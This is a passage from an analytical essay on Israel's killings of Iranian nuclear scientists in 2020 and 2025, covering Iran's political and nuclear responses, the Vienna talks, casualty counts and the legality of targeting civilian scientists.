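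The case cannot show whether Iran would have made concessions to Israel in exchange for an end to the killings, because nobody offered it that bargain. Israel was not a party to either agreement and could still undermine them, so Iran's safety from further attacks depended on Israel's restraint and on whatever influence Washington chose to use.

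## The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020

On 27 November 2020, attackers shot Mohsen Fakhrizadeh dead on a road east of Tehran, ending a pause of almost nine years in the killings. President Donald Trump had taken the United States out of the nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, and from 2019 Iran broke the deal's limits in steps. On 3 November 2020 Trump lost the presidential election to Joe Biden, who had offered to rejoin the deal if Iran complied with it again. Fakhrizadeh died 54 days before Biden took office. Iran's leaders therefore had to judge what those behind the killing wanted while deciding whether to bargain with Washington again.

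### The manager of Iran's weapons work

Fakhrizadeh, born in Qom in 1961, was a physicist and an officer of the Revolutionary Guards who taught at a university linked to the Guards. He took over the Physics Research Center in 1998, according to JNS, a news agency that covers Israel and Jewish affairs. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) traces weapons-related work at the center to the late 1980s. In the early 2000s, under Fakhrizadeh's leadership, that work became concentrated in the Amad Plan. According to the IAEA's information, Iran halted the plan in late 2003, fully documented the work, and cleaned or disposed of the equipment and workplaces so that little evidence of it would remain.

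Fakhrizadeh later founded the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND, from its Farsi initials), which Western governments regard as the Amad Plan's successor. Iran told the agency that the Amad Plan had never existed as part of a weapons program, though it confirmed much of what the inspectors knew about the organizations involved. The agency concluded that Iran had a structure suitable for coordinating weapons work until the end of 2003, and that activities after that date were not coordinated.

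Accounts of SPND's purpose differ. A week after the killing, FDD (2020) wrote that files Israel took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 indicate that Iranian officials wanted to hide their progress from inspectors while making further progress possible. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Shock Wave Generator for Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program*, which draws on the same archive, found that Iran made it a priority to keep the staff of that part of the weapons effort, and that SPND appears to have inherited them. In June 2020 the US State Department reported that veterans of the weapons program were still doing work under Fakhrizadeh that had both civilian and weapons uses. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations instead credited him with a leading role in developing Iran's first home-made coronavirus test kit, though he may have done both kinds of work.

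Fakhrizadeh was known more for running the work than for any discovery. The IAEA divided bomb-related activities into 12 areas, including procurement and the development of detonators. Each area needs specialists, and universities can train more of them. Someone also has to know who can do each job, in what order the jobs must be done and whom to trust with the secret, and has to win money and protection from the country's leaders. Fakhrizadeh had done this for about twenty years, and after 2003 he also had to keep a team together without a full weapons program to employ it. Raphael Ofek, an Israeli analyst, told JNS that Fakhrizadeh's role would have begun as soon as Iran had enough fissile material for a bomb. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, thought that nobody could replace him at the same level.

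These judgments came largely from Israelis, who had reason to think the killing worthwhile. Fakhrizadeh also had seventeen years in which he could have trained deputies. The Institute for Science and International Security listed management experience among Iran's losses in June 2025, so Iran had evidently kept some after his death.

### Delaying a bomb or spoiling a deal

Israel neither confirmed nor denied killing Fakhrizadeh, but according to USIP, a senior American official told CNN that Israel had done it. Yossi Cohen, who had just stepped down as head of the Mossad, came close to admitting it in a television interview in June 2021.

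Israeli officials presented Fakhrizadeh as a danger because of what he could build. In 2018 Netanyahu named him on television as the head of the Amad Plan and told viewers to remember the name. The New York Times reported in September 2021, based on interviews with Israeli, Iranian and American officials, that Israel had watched him since 2007 and had planned to kill him in 2009 but called it off for fear of an ambush. The interim nuclear deal was still four years away in 2009, so Israel cannot have first wanted to kill him in order to wreck it. Cohen also said in his interview that Israel might spare a scientist who was willing to change profession and stop endangering it. If he meant it, Israel was offering individual scientists an assurance, and it objected to them because of what they could build.

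Iran had less weapons work to delay in 2020 than these statements imply. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, a study of Iran's strategy up to 2025, describes Iran after 2003 as a hedger, a state that keeps the option of a bomb without building one. American intelligence judged until mid-2024 that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. If that is right, killing Fakhrizadeh could only slow a weapons effort that Iran had not yet decided to start. An attacker who wanted to deny Iran a bomb permanently might still have thought the killing worthwhile, because a hedger can later decide to build one.

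Rouhani's government offered another explanation, that Israel wanted a crisis before Trump left office. On 14 December Rouhani said that the main aim had been to create "instability and war" in the Trump administration's last days, according to The Iran Primer, a website run by the United States Institute of Peace. A military adviser to Khamenei also thought that the United States and Israel wanted a full-blown war, Crisis Group reported. A war would have ended the deal, but even without one, Israel could have made a return to the deal harder by provoking Iran into steps that Biden could not ignore.

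The New York Times account partly supports this explanation. According to its sources, Israel's planners were encouraged by Iran's mild response to the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, and by the growing likelihood that Trump would lose to a candidate who wanted to revive the deal. But preparations began in late 2019 or early 2020, before anyone could know who would win, so the election explains the timing of the killing better than it explains the decision to carry it out.

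An Israeli government that wanted only to delay a bomb would also have had reason to hurry. Trump had left the deal himself, and Biden might object to killings in Iran, as Obama's officials reportedly had. Israel may well have had both motives, and an attacker with either one would probably have acted before January, so the timing shows little about Israel's aims.

### The argument in Tehran and the December law

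Iran's leaders blamed Israel within a day and promised to punish it, but they disagreed about when and how. Rouhani said on 28 November that the response would come at the proper time and that Iranians were too smart to fall into a Zionist trap. WNYC's *Iran Vows Retaliation In 'Proper Time' For Nuclear Scientist's Killing* quotes him as saying, "They are thinking to create chaos." His spokesman, Ali Rabiei, warned against the "trap" of linking the assassination to nuclear negotiations. The hardline newspaper Kayhan called for strikes on the Israeli port of Haifa if Israel proved to be responsible, and protesters outside Rouhani's house chanted "no submission, no concessions with America, only war!"

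Rouhani's opponents in Iran also held him and his team responsible for the death of Fakhrizadeh, whom he had honored in February 2016 for helping to secure the nuclear deal, according to Asia Times (2020). Some claimed that officials had given the IAEA access to the scientist. The two camps already disagreed about the deal, as the National Iranian American Council (2020), a Washington group that follows Iranian politics, pointed out. Rouhani's government had mostly argued for restraint and for keeping the deal alive while Trump was in office. The Iran specialist Ray Takeyh, in *What's the Fallout From the Killing of a Top Iranian Nuclear Scientist?*, expected the death to intensify the debate over rejoining the deal under Biden.

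The conservative-dominated parliament acted first. On 1 December, four days after the killing, members voted for the outline of a bill to breach the deal on a large scale, shouting "Death to America!" and "Death to Israel!", according to Al-Monitor's *Iran MPs vote for nuclear deal breaches after scientist’s assassination* (2020). Lawmakers had reportedly introduced the bill in August. The killing gave them the votes and the mood to pass it quickly, and made it politically harder for Rouhani to resist.

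The bill, titled "Strategic Action to Lift Sanctions" according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, required the government to resume enriching uranium to 20 percent at once and to stockpile 120 kg of it a year. Iran had until then been enriching to about 4.5 percent, as The Iran Primer's *Part 6* notes. The bill would also suspend Iran's voluntary application of the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access than ordinary inspections, if the other parties to the deal did not keep their commitments.

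On 2 December Rouhani told his cabinet that the government disagreed with the bill and thought it "detrimental to the process of diplomatic activities." The Guardian Council, a panel of twelve jurists and scholars who can veto laws, approved the bill with one change that helped him, which gave the other powers two months instead of one to lift sanctions on Iranian oil and banking. On 5 December the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates Iran's security policy, tried to end the quarrel. According to EA WorldView (2020), it said that the public arguments about the bill, not the bill itself, undermined national interests.

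The law combined coercion with an assurance. Iran would enrich more uranium and show inspectors less, but would have reason to stop if sanctions ended. The lawmakers blamed Israel for the killing but directed the law at Washington and the European governments. They set a deadline for a bargain, which they would have had no reason to do if they had thought every bargain useless. They seem to have concluded that Iran had made its concessions in 2015 without receiving the promised return, and the killing strengthened their case for making the other side concede first.

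### Enrichment to 20 and then 60 percent

The government carried out the law it had opposed. On 4 January 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent at Fordow. On 23 February, after the law's deadline had passed without sanctions relief, it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Two days earlier Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had reached an understanding in Tehran that limited the loss of monitoring. Iran would keep the recordings from certain monitoring equipment for up to three months and hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions. Inspectors kept their ordinary access to declared nuclear material but lost much of their ability to look elsewhere.

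On 11 April an explosion cut the power to the centrifuges at Natanz. American and Israeli intelligence officials told The New York Times that Israel had played a role and that repairs could take up to nine months. The head of the Iranian parliament's research center said thousands of centrifuges were destroyed. Two days later Iran told the IAEA that it would enrich to 60 percent, higher than it ever had and above the 20 percent target in parliament's law. It began that week, and Rouhani presented the step as an answer to the sabotage.

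| Date | Iran's step | Most direct cause |
|---|---|---|
| From mid-2019 | Exceeded the deal's limits on enrichment and stockpiles | US withdrawal and renewed sanctions |
| December 2020 | Passed the law | The killing, which sped up an existing bill |
| 4 January 2021 | Began enriching to 20 percent | The law |
| 23 February 2021 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol | The law, after sanctions relief failed to come |
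| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60 percent | Sabotage at Natanz |

Iran was already breaching the nuclear deal in response to the American withdrawal when Fakhrizadeh was killed. By November 2020 it held 12 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran in 2020*, which describes the breaches as measured moves to make European governments offset the American sanctions. The review also records an explosion in July 2020 that wrecked the main hall for assembling centrifuges at Natanz. Iran may therefore have been responding to both the explosion and the killing when it told the IAEA on 3 December that it would quadruple the number of advanced centrifuges in the underground plant at Natanz.

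The killing made the clearest difference to Iran's move to 20 percent enrichment, which mattered more than the number suggests. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. At 4.5 percent enrichment that ratio falls to about 21 to one, at 20 percent to four to one, and at 60 percent to two to three. Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade (around 90 percent) is done by the time it reaches 20 percent. By October 2023 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* Under the 2015 nuclear deal it would have needed about a year.

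Iran would have needed a working device as well as enriched uranium, so faster enrichment does not prove that the killing backfired. Work on the two can overlap, so the time to a bomb is roughly the time the slower one takes. If building a device would have taken a year in 2020, and losing Fakhrizadeh added six months, the time to a bomb would have grown to eighteen months even as the uranium became available sooner. The six months are invented, and nobody outside Iran can measure the real figure. After February 2021, inspectors were also less likely to notice if weapons work resumed.

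The same study reports that in 2024, less than four years after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran quietly advanced its weaponization work. His death had not removed Iran's ability to do this once its leaders felt exposed enough to want to. *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, a Majalla article, places his killing in a campaign against Iran's nuclear knowledge that also included the theft of the archive. Killing one manager could not stop the others from training successors.

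### What Iran's leaders said Israel wanted

Khamenei came closest to saying that Israel's aims were unlimited. At the funeral on 30 November, a representative read a statement in which Khamenei called it vain to hope that negotiations could end the hostility, because Iran's enemies "oppose the nature of the Islamic Republic establishment" and would never stop (state television's translation, printed in the Press Herald). No concession can satisfy an attacker who objects to the nature of a government.

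Khamenei had reached this view before the killing. In May 2018, two weeks after Trump left the deal, he said the first lesson was that the Islamic Republic could not deal with the United States. His conduct after the funeral was also less absolute than his words. On 14 April 2021, three days after the explosion at Natanz, he set terms for talks that were already under way. "Sanctions must be removed first," he said, according to The Iran Primer's record of his statements, and once Iran was certain of that, "we will carry out our commitments." His reason was that the other side had broken its promises "tens of times." He also warned his officials not to let the negotiations drag on.

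Khamenei thought that no concession would end the hostility, but he was still willing to trade one for sanctions relief, and these positions are consistent. In the earlier example, Iran gained 5 units from relief and lost 3 from the concession. If Iran thinks that Washington will deliver the relief with probability *r*, conceding is worth 5*r* − 3, which is positive only if *r* is more than 0.6. An Iranian leader who put *r* at 0.8 in 2015 and at 0.5 after Trump's withdrawal would have gone from an expected gain of 1 to an expected loss of 0.5 even if no scientist had been killed. An Israeli killing lowers *r* only if Tehran thinks that Washington took part or would let Israel undo the relief. Khamenei asked for the relief first to protect Iran against a broken American promise, but getting it first would not have protected Iran against another killing.

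Rouhani described a narrower Israeli aim, tied to the few weeks before the US presidency changed hands. This account suited him, because his presidency rested on the nuclear deal, and if Israel was trying to provoke Iran, he could call restraint a way of defeating it. He also said that many others like Fakhrizadeh would make up for the loss. His spokesman warned against linking the assassination to the negotiations, which fits this reading, and nothing in the government's public statements suggests that it thought concessions to Washington were useless.

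Zarif called the killing "desperate warmongering" and wrote that Israel had "aggression in its DNA." Taken literally, the second phrase would mean that Israel's aims were unlimited, but he used it while asking European governments to condemn the attack. After the Natanz explosion he said more specifically that the Zionists wanted revenge "because of our progress in the way to lift sanctions" and had said publicly that they would not allow it. On this account Israel feared that talks would succeed, which gave Iran a reason to continue them. Other officials described an attempt to hold back Iranian science. The ambassador to the United Nations said that the attackers wanted to disrupt the country's scientific and technological development, which amounts to accusing them of trying to deny Iran that development permanently.

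The speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, said that only a strong reaction would make the enemy regret what it had done. The conservative newspaper Vatan-e Emrooz wrote, "If we don't hit them, they hit us," in The Iran Primer's translation. Both thought that Iran's restraint had invited the attack, and the reported Israeli view of Iran's response to Soleimani's death suggests that they were at least partly right. An enemy that attacks because it expects little retaliation need not have unlimited aims. The protesters outside Rouhani's house came nearer to rejecting all concessions, but they did not make policy.

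### Indirect talks in Vienna

On 6 April 2021, a little over four months after the killing, Iran and the remaining parties to the deal met in Vienna to discuss reviving it. Iran would not meet the Americans directly, so European diplomats carried messages between them. The United States had openly killed Soleimani fifteen months earlier, though under a different president. Iran's negotiators returned to Vienna within a week of the Natanz explosion. If Israel meant the killing or the sabotage to prevent talks, it did not succeed.

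The talks went through six rounds before they broke off on 20 June, two days after Ebrahim Raisi, a conservative, won the election to succeed Rouhani. They resumed at the end of November with a new Iranian team, and by early March 2022 the negotiators had nearly finished a text. Then Russia, under sanctions for invading Ukraine, demanded guarantees for its trade with Iran, and the talks paused. In later contacts, the two sides disagreed over Iran's demands that the United States take the Revolutionary Guards off its list of terrorist organizations and that the IAEA close an inquiry into uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared. By September 2022 the effort had stalled.

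Iran had also asked for a guarantee that no later American president would leave the deal again, which Biden could not give because he could not bind his successors. This was a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described, and it arose from Trump's withdrawal, which Iran would have remembered even if Fakhrizadeh had not been killed. The dispute over the Revolutionary Guards dated from 2019, when Trump designated them a foreign terrorist organization. Fakhrizadeh's death did not cause the IAEA's inquiry either, which concerned traces of older nuclear work, some of it from the years when he ran the Amad Plan.

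The killing affected the talks through the December law. By the time Biden's negotiators started work, Iran was making 20 percent uranium and inspectors could see less of its nuclear program, so each side had more to undo. Iran could dilute the uranium or ship it abroad, but it could not unlearn what its engineers had discovered by running advanced centrifuges. The law strengthened Iran's threat but made its promise to stop less believable. This fits an argument by the political scientist Tristan Volpe, cited in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, that a state able to make fissile material can press others for concessions, but that the closer it comes to a bomb, the harder it is to convince them it will stop.

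Shortly before leaving office, in July 2021, Rouhani complained that the law had taken away his government's chance of an agreement. He had an obvious interest in blaming parliament, and when his term ended, his government and Biden's still had not settled who should act first. But the law limited what he could offer during the only months he and Biden were both in office, and without the killing, parliament might have passed it later or in a weaker form. Raisi's election and the war in Ukraine then added obstacles that nobody could have planned for in November 2020.

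## The open killing of Iran's nuclear scientists in June 2025

Iran and the United States were negotiating again in the spring of 2025, and in mid-April President Trump gave Iran 60 days to accept a nuclear deal. The deadline passed on 12 June, with another round of talks due on 15 June. Early on 13 June Israel attacked Iran, hitting apartment blocks in Tehran where nuclear scientists lived among its first targets. According to *Killing the 'brain trust'*, a Washington Post investigation (Mekhennet, Strobel et al., 2026), Washington knew that Israel had decided to strike, and the planned talks were a ruse.

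Before June 2025, attackers had killed Iranian scientists one at a time, in the street or on the road, and Israel had never formally admitted involvement. That month Israel killed nine in its opening strikes, while also bombing enrichment plants, missile launchers and air defenses. Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, a physicist who ran Islamic Azad University, died in his sixth-floor apartment. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who had survived the bombing of November 2010, died about two hours later. The next day the Israeli military published the nine men's names and specialties in a statement, IDF (2025), that called them "significant knowledge centers" in Iran's nuclear project. In a letter to the Security Council, Israel also said its targets included "key individuals" in Iran's pursuit of nuclear weapons.

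Because Israel claimed the killings, it could say publicly what would prevent more of them. An attacker that denies a killing cannot do this, so Iran's leaders had to guess in 2012 and 2020. In 2025 Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, told the Associated Press that the scientists had died "not because of the fact that they knew physics" but because of their personal part in making a nuclear weapon (*Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack*, Arab News, 2025). By Schelling's standard of connectedness, this explanation tied the killings closely to a single demand. But Israel also killed the heads of Iran's armed forces in the same campaign, which Netanyahu called a "war against the regime in Tehran," according to an Israeli foreign ministry paper in the journal JUSTICE (2026). Those facts were better evidence of whether Israel wanted to remove Iran's government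 than the scientists' deaths were.

### From 100 names to about a dozen

Israeli intelligence analysts listed the 100 scientists they thought most important to Iran's program and then cut the list to roughly a dozen, Mekhennet and colleagues report. They compiled a file on each man's work, movements and home. In Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026), a television documentary made with the Post, a commander who helped plan the killings said the planners chose the people they thought critical to Iran's pursuit of a weapon, because "knowledge is the core asset of any weaponization program."

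Cutting the list is only modest evidence that the attacker's aims were limited. An attacker that wanted to end nuclear science in Iran would have reason to go after all 100 people on the original list and their students. But the planners needed the intelligence and the means to reach each target in a particular apartment, which must have restricted how many they could attempt.

Opportunity also explains much of the timing. An Israeli air force general told the Post that plans became concrete after Israel crippled Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and the Assad government in Syria fell in December 2024. Israel had also destroyed some of Iran's best air defenses in October 2024. In the earlier worked example, a killing was strong evidence of unlimited aims only if attackers with limited aims would rarely do the same. Any attacker will kill more readily when the risk is lower, so the jump from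 one death in 2020 to nine in a single night does not show that Israel's aims had grown.

Israel also had a new reason to fear these scientists. From 2023 the CIA gathered intelligence that researchers at SPND were looking for quicker ways to build a bomb, in case Khamenei lifted his religious ruling against nuclear weapons. The agency thought they could make a crude device in about six months from the uranium Iran already had, though they could not test it first or deliver it by missile. Neither the CIA nor the Mossad believed that Iran had begun building one, but Israeli analysts were not sure they would notice in time if it did. Grossi told Frontline that his inspectors had no credible information that Iran was developing a weapon. If these assessments were right, the scientists Israel attacked were looking for faster ways to build a bomb that their government had not yet decided to build.

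### How many scientists died, and who died with them

Published counts of the scientists killed range from six to more than 30. Aletihad's *At least six scientists killed in major Israeli attack on Iran* (2025) gave the lowest count on the first day, relying on Iranian reports. Swan and Nuki's *Iran Sends Surviving Nuclear Scientists into Hiding* (2025) gave the highest in The Telegraph two months later.

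| Count | Who counted | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 6 | Iranian media, 13 June | Scientists and academics killed overnight |
| 9 | Israeli military, 14 June | Scientists it named as killed in the opening strikes |
| 11 | Israeli military, later list | The nine and two more |
| At least 14 | Zarka, 23 June | "Physicists and nuclear engineers," in the AP's words |
| 19 | Institute for Science and International Security | The military's 11 and eight others named in Iranian media |
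| More than 30 | The Telegraph, August | Iranian "researchers" |

The Israeli military's two figures are consistent. Its later list adds Asghar Hashemitabar, a specialist in explosive testing, and Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, whom Israel killed on 24 June, the last day of the war. Zarka gave his figure the day before Seddighi Saber died, and the AP printed no names with it, so nobody can match it to either list. Jordan and Whitlark use Zarka's figure in their count.

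The Institute for Science and International Security found no evidence that any of the eight extra people on the longest named list had worked for SPND or the Amad Plan, though little public information exists about them. One was an antenna specialist whose work had military uses. Another was Hashemitabar's wife, who had a doctorate in chemical engineering, and a third was an AI researcher who may have died only because a building across from his home exploded. Iranian media named another man, whom the Institute could identify only as either a scholar of international relations or a young engineer. Ali Bekai Karimi, also one of the eight, may be the same person as Ali Bakouei Katrimi, who has a very similar name and is on the military's list. Eleven is the best count of the people Israel says it chose to kill for weapons work, while nineteen is closer to a count of everyone killed whom someone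 in Iran described as a scientist.

The strikes also killed families and neighbors. The Post and the open-source investigators at Bellingcat verified 71 civilian casualties in five of the strikes on scientists. L'Orient Today's *'Unprecedented operation'* and The Jerusalem Post reported this as 71 deaths, but the Post wrote "casualties," which can include the wounded. The Post confirmed ten civilian deaths at Tehranchi's building, including a two-month-old baby. On 13 June a strike on Seddighi Saber's home in Tehran missed him and killed his 17-year-old son. Israel later killed Seddighi Saber at a relative's home in northern Iran, where he was for the mourning, and the Post verified 15 civilian deaths there, including four minors. The deaths at these three sites total 26.

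A microbiologist who lived three floors below Tehranchi told Frontline that he had lost his daughter, his son-in-law and his grandson. He knew Tehranchi as a physicist and the head of a university. Another member of the family said they had not known Tehranchi was important to the government. A senior Israeli intelligence officer told the Post that limiting such harm had been a major consideration in the planning.

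### What the eleven men knew

The Institute's study is the most detailed public account of the victims. It draws on the archive that Israel took from Tehran in 2018, American sanctions notices, Iranian obituaries and the men's publications. It sorts the eleven men on the military's list by expertise as follows. Most had more than one specialty, so the numbers add up to more than eleven.

| Expertise | Number of the eleven | Part of a weapons program it serves |
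|---|---|---|
| Explosives and their initiation | 6 | The device |
| Neutron initiators, which start the chain reaction | 4 | The device |
| Diagnostics for testing components | 4 | The device |
| Computer codes and simulation | At least 3 | The device |
| Ballistic missiles | 3 | Delivery |
| Buying equipment abroad | 2 | Any part |
| Theory of gas centrifuges | 2 | Fissile material |
| Nuclear propulsion for submarines | 2 | None directly |

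The list leans heavily towards weaponization experts. The two men with centrifuge expertise had done only theoretical work on centrifuges, and both were nuclear engineering professors whose other research mattered more to the Institute. An attacker trying to stop all Iranian nuclear work would have had reason to kill the people who ran the enrichment plants as well. The victims of 2010 to 2012 included a supervisor from the Natanz enrichment plant, so the choice of targets in 2025 fits a demand limited to weapons better than a demand to end all nuclear work.

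Nine of the eleven had worked in the Amad Plan, and all had worked for SPND or had ties to it, six as senior managers. Their average age was 60, so they were typically in their late thirties when Iran halted the plan in 2003. The youngest, Amir Hossein Feghhi, would have been about 25.

The evidence of weapons work is stronger for some of the men than for others. The United States had already sanctioned seven of them, mostly for weapons-related work. For the other four, including Feghhi, the evidence is mainly what unnamed government sources told FDD, the Washington think tank. The Institute adds that their published research could be useful in weapons design, but reactor physicists everywhere publish on similar subjects. Israel Hayom's *Iran attempts to hide surviving nuclear scientists from Israel* (2025) describes Feghhi as a leading figure in radioactive medicines who discussed cancer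 treatment on state television in 2022, though he could have worked on weapons too.

Ten of the eleven held university posts, five of them at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran. The Institute traces this pattern to meetings in August and September 2003, when the leaders of the Amad Plan were deciding how to shrink it and hide what remained. Memoranda in the archive record a plan to divide the work into "overt" and "covert" parts. Overt work needed an innocent explanation, and universities offered one, along with recruits. Tehranchi told the others that staff numbers would not fall. Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, the theorist whose killing in 2010 seemed hard to connect with bomb design, also attended and urged them to keep their best staff. If the memoranda are genuine, he was much closer to the weapons effort than his field suggested, and the campaign that began with his death was aimed more closely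 at weapons than it appeared.

The Institute for Science and International Security reports that Israel also destroyed a copy of the nuclear archive in the basement of what was apparently SPND's headquarters, along with workshops and laboratories for weapons development. The foreign ministry's paper in JUSTICE lists archives of weapons knowledge as examples of military targets. A team that has lost its senior members can learn a good deal from their notes, so killing the scientists and destroying their records does more damage than doing either alone.

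### Lost knowledge and trained successors

The Institute argues from this that Israel did lasting harm. Iran could absorb the earlier, isolated killings, but those of June 2025 came together with the loss of documents and equipment. The Institute notes that knowledge can be "forgotten, lost, or suppressed," although people often say it cannot be destroyed. Secret programs limit what each person knows to prevent leaks, so probably only a few people understood the latest work and how the parts were meant to fit together. Their successors would start with less information and run greater personal risks. MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing about a slow loss of skill, whereas Israel was trying to cause a sudden one.

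Iranian officials disagreed about the loss. Mohammad Eslami, the head of the Atomic Energy Organization, told Frontline that the effect was "zero" because the dead were "university lecturers" who did not work for his organization. But one of them, Abbasi-Davani, had run the organization, and the Institute lists another, Feghhi, as the organization's deputy head. The president of Shahid Beheshti University acknowledged that the deaths had left a gap that would take time to fill, though he had no doubt the university could fill it.

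Several outside analysts expected the same. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who worked on nonproliferation, told the AP that Iran had substitutes "in maybe the next league down" who would eventually finish the job. He thought the blueprints would survive and the next generation of doctoral students could work from them. In his view, killing people and bombing facilities together would set Iran back further than either alone, but Iran would rebuild. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russia's nuclear arsenal, put more weight on uranium. Once a state has the material, he said, "the rest is reasonably well-known." Mekhennet and colleagues report that Grossi told Frontline Iran still had almost 900 pounds (about 400 kg) of uranium enriched to 60 percent, though it was unclear whether Iran could get to it. Sources told Nilo Tabrizy, one of the Post's reporters, that Israel had gone after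 older scientists and that Iran had spent a decade or more pushing people to study theoretical physics and nuclear work.

The two camps disagree about how long the delay will last, and about whether the successors can continue from where the dead scientists stopped or must repeat work that Iran finished twenty years ago. Their positions are closer than they sound, since the Institute does not claim that Iran could never build a bomb.

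The best measure of how long the killings delayed Iran would be the time a new team takes to build a crude device, which the CIA thought the old team could do in about six months. If Iran's leaders ordered one and could reach their uranium, finishing within a year would mean the successors were ready, while taking several years would mean the dead scientists had been hard to replace. A team that repeated the explosive and neutron experiments of the early 2000s would probably be recovering lost skills, while one that went straight to the remaining problems would have inherited those skills.

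The damage to the program depends on how many experts survived in each specialty, but the Institute's figures count only the dead. Losing four experts on neutron initiators would hurt a program that had five far more than one that had fifteen. The dead men's ages also make the loss harder to judge. Men of 60 had hands-on experience of the Amad Plan that younger colleagues lacked, but a program that could see them nearing retirement had good reason to train replacements. In some cases, Israel may have killed men who would have retired within five or ten years anyway.

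If Iran does not build a bomb, that would not settle the question, because its leaders may not want one, may be unable to dig out the uranium, or may fear another attack. Inspectors have been shut out of the bombed sites since the war, so outsiders would also have trouble telling whether Iran cannot proceed with its program or is waiting.

### When an army may attack a civilian scientist

The law of war requires armies to distinguish combatants from civilians and forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. A scientist who belongs to the armed forces is a lawful target at any time, whatever his duties. A civilian loses protection only "for such time" as he takes a direct part in hostilities. The main text for this rule is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Neither Israel nor Iran is a party to it, but most lawyers regard the rule as binding on all states by custom.

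What counts as a direct part is less clear. The International Committee of the Red Cross spent five years discussing it with experts and in 2009 published its own guidance, because they could not agree. Michael Schmitt, an American military lawyer who took part, explains the guidance in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), which he wrote during the war. The guidance sets three tests, and a civilian's act must meet all of them:

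1. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy.
2. It must cause that harm directly.
3. The actor's side must have designed it to help one party to the conflict and hurt the other.

Schmitt thinks a scientist building a nuclear weapon easily passes the first test, because merely possessing the weapon would change how the enemy fights. The harm need only be likely, so the weapon does not have to exist yet. The third test excludes a researcher whose general work happens to help a weapons program and someone wholly unaware of his role, but not a scientist who works on the weapon under duress.

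Most of the dispute is about direct causation. The guidance requires the harm to follow in one causal step, and it lists scientific research and weapons design as work that normally does not meet this test. The experts agreed that an army could not attack workers in a munitions factory on that ground. But a footnote records doubts about extreme cases, such as that of the nuclear weapons experts of the Second World War, where a civilian's expertise might decide the outcome of a war.

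Schmitt thinks the one-step rule is too strict. He compares the scientist to someone who makes roadside bombs. Experts with military experience thought an army could attack a bomb-maker even away from his workshop. Schmitt would ask whether a person is an integral part of the process of defeating the enemy. He also cites the late Hays Parks, an American military lawyer, who suggested asking whether a state exempts someone from military service because he is more valuable in his civilian job. Schmitt leaned towards thinking the Israeli strikes were lawful, but he had not seen Israel's intelligence and said he lacked the facts to decide. Laurie Blank, a law professor whom the AP consulted, also thought it was too early for a definite answer.

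Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann reach the opposite conclusion in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025). They find no confirmation that the scientists killed belonged to the armed forces, as Fakhrizadeh had, so they treat them as civilians. They argue that research is only indirect participation in hostilities and that deliberately killing a researcher is a war crime. They call the American view, which allows attacks on key weapons scientists, a minority position. The Iranian jurist Shahram Zarneshan, in the Persian-language article *Targeted Assassination of Nuclear Scientists in Israel's Attack on Iran*, calls Israel's reading expansive and one-sided. He notes that the IAEA had repeatedly said it had no conclusive evidence that Iran was diverting nuclear material to a military program.

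In its paper in JUSTICE, Israel's foreign ministry defends the killings on two grounds. It says some of the dead were military scientists who belonged to Iran's armed forces. It says the others, who worked for SPND, were direct participants with exceptional expertise, which they were "actively employing" in order to use nuclear weapons against Israel. This wording closely follows the footnote's exception. But the ministry also says the SPND scientists were working on the assembly of nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the Post's report that neither the Mossad nor the CIA thought Iran had started building one. Israel's case is stronger if fewer steps remained between the scientists' work and a usable bomb, but according to the CIA, Khamenei still had to take the decisive one.

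Even if all eleven men were lawful targets, their families and neighbors were not. Israel had to take feasible precautions to protect them and could not carry out a strike if it expected civilian harm that was excessive relative to the military advantage it sought. A lawyer would have to judge each strike separately, knowing how much civilian harm the planners expected and how much military advantage they saw in killing that man.

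### The threats to the survivors

During the war Israel used social media to threaten a much larger group of scientists. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that Israel warned them they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, and offered rewards and safety to informants. The Israeli military's Persian-language account also suggested that Iranians contact the Mossad, according to The Times of Israel's *In Persian-language message, IDF suggests Iranians make contact with Mossad* (2025). In August The Telegraph reported that Israel had a list of about 100 surviving scientists. Ynetnews' *'Dead men walking'* relays a report that Israel believed the scientists had to either risk their lives by continuing their work or change careers.

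A warning like this implies that those who stop will live. Israel killed about a dozen people from a list of 100, which left many others it could warn. Zarka expected that anyone asked to join a future weapons program "will think twice about it." Israel's legal argument about SPND's staff is also consistent with sparing those who stop, since a civilian who loses protection by taking part regains it when he stops, although a military scientist would have to leave the forces first.

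The offer can persuade scientists only if they believe that stopping would have saved the men who died, and the choice of victims gives them some reason to doubt it. Abbasi-Davani had left the Atomic Energy Organization in 2013 and gone into politics. Shortly before his death he said on television that he would work on nuclear weapons if asked, which suggests that nobody had asked him. The IDF posted its announcement of his death alongside an interview he had given that May. The Institute claims that all eleven men had worked for SPND or had ties to it, but this does not establish how many were still working on weapons in June 2025. If Israel killed Abbasi-Davani for what he knew and might do, he could not have saved himself by stopping.

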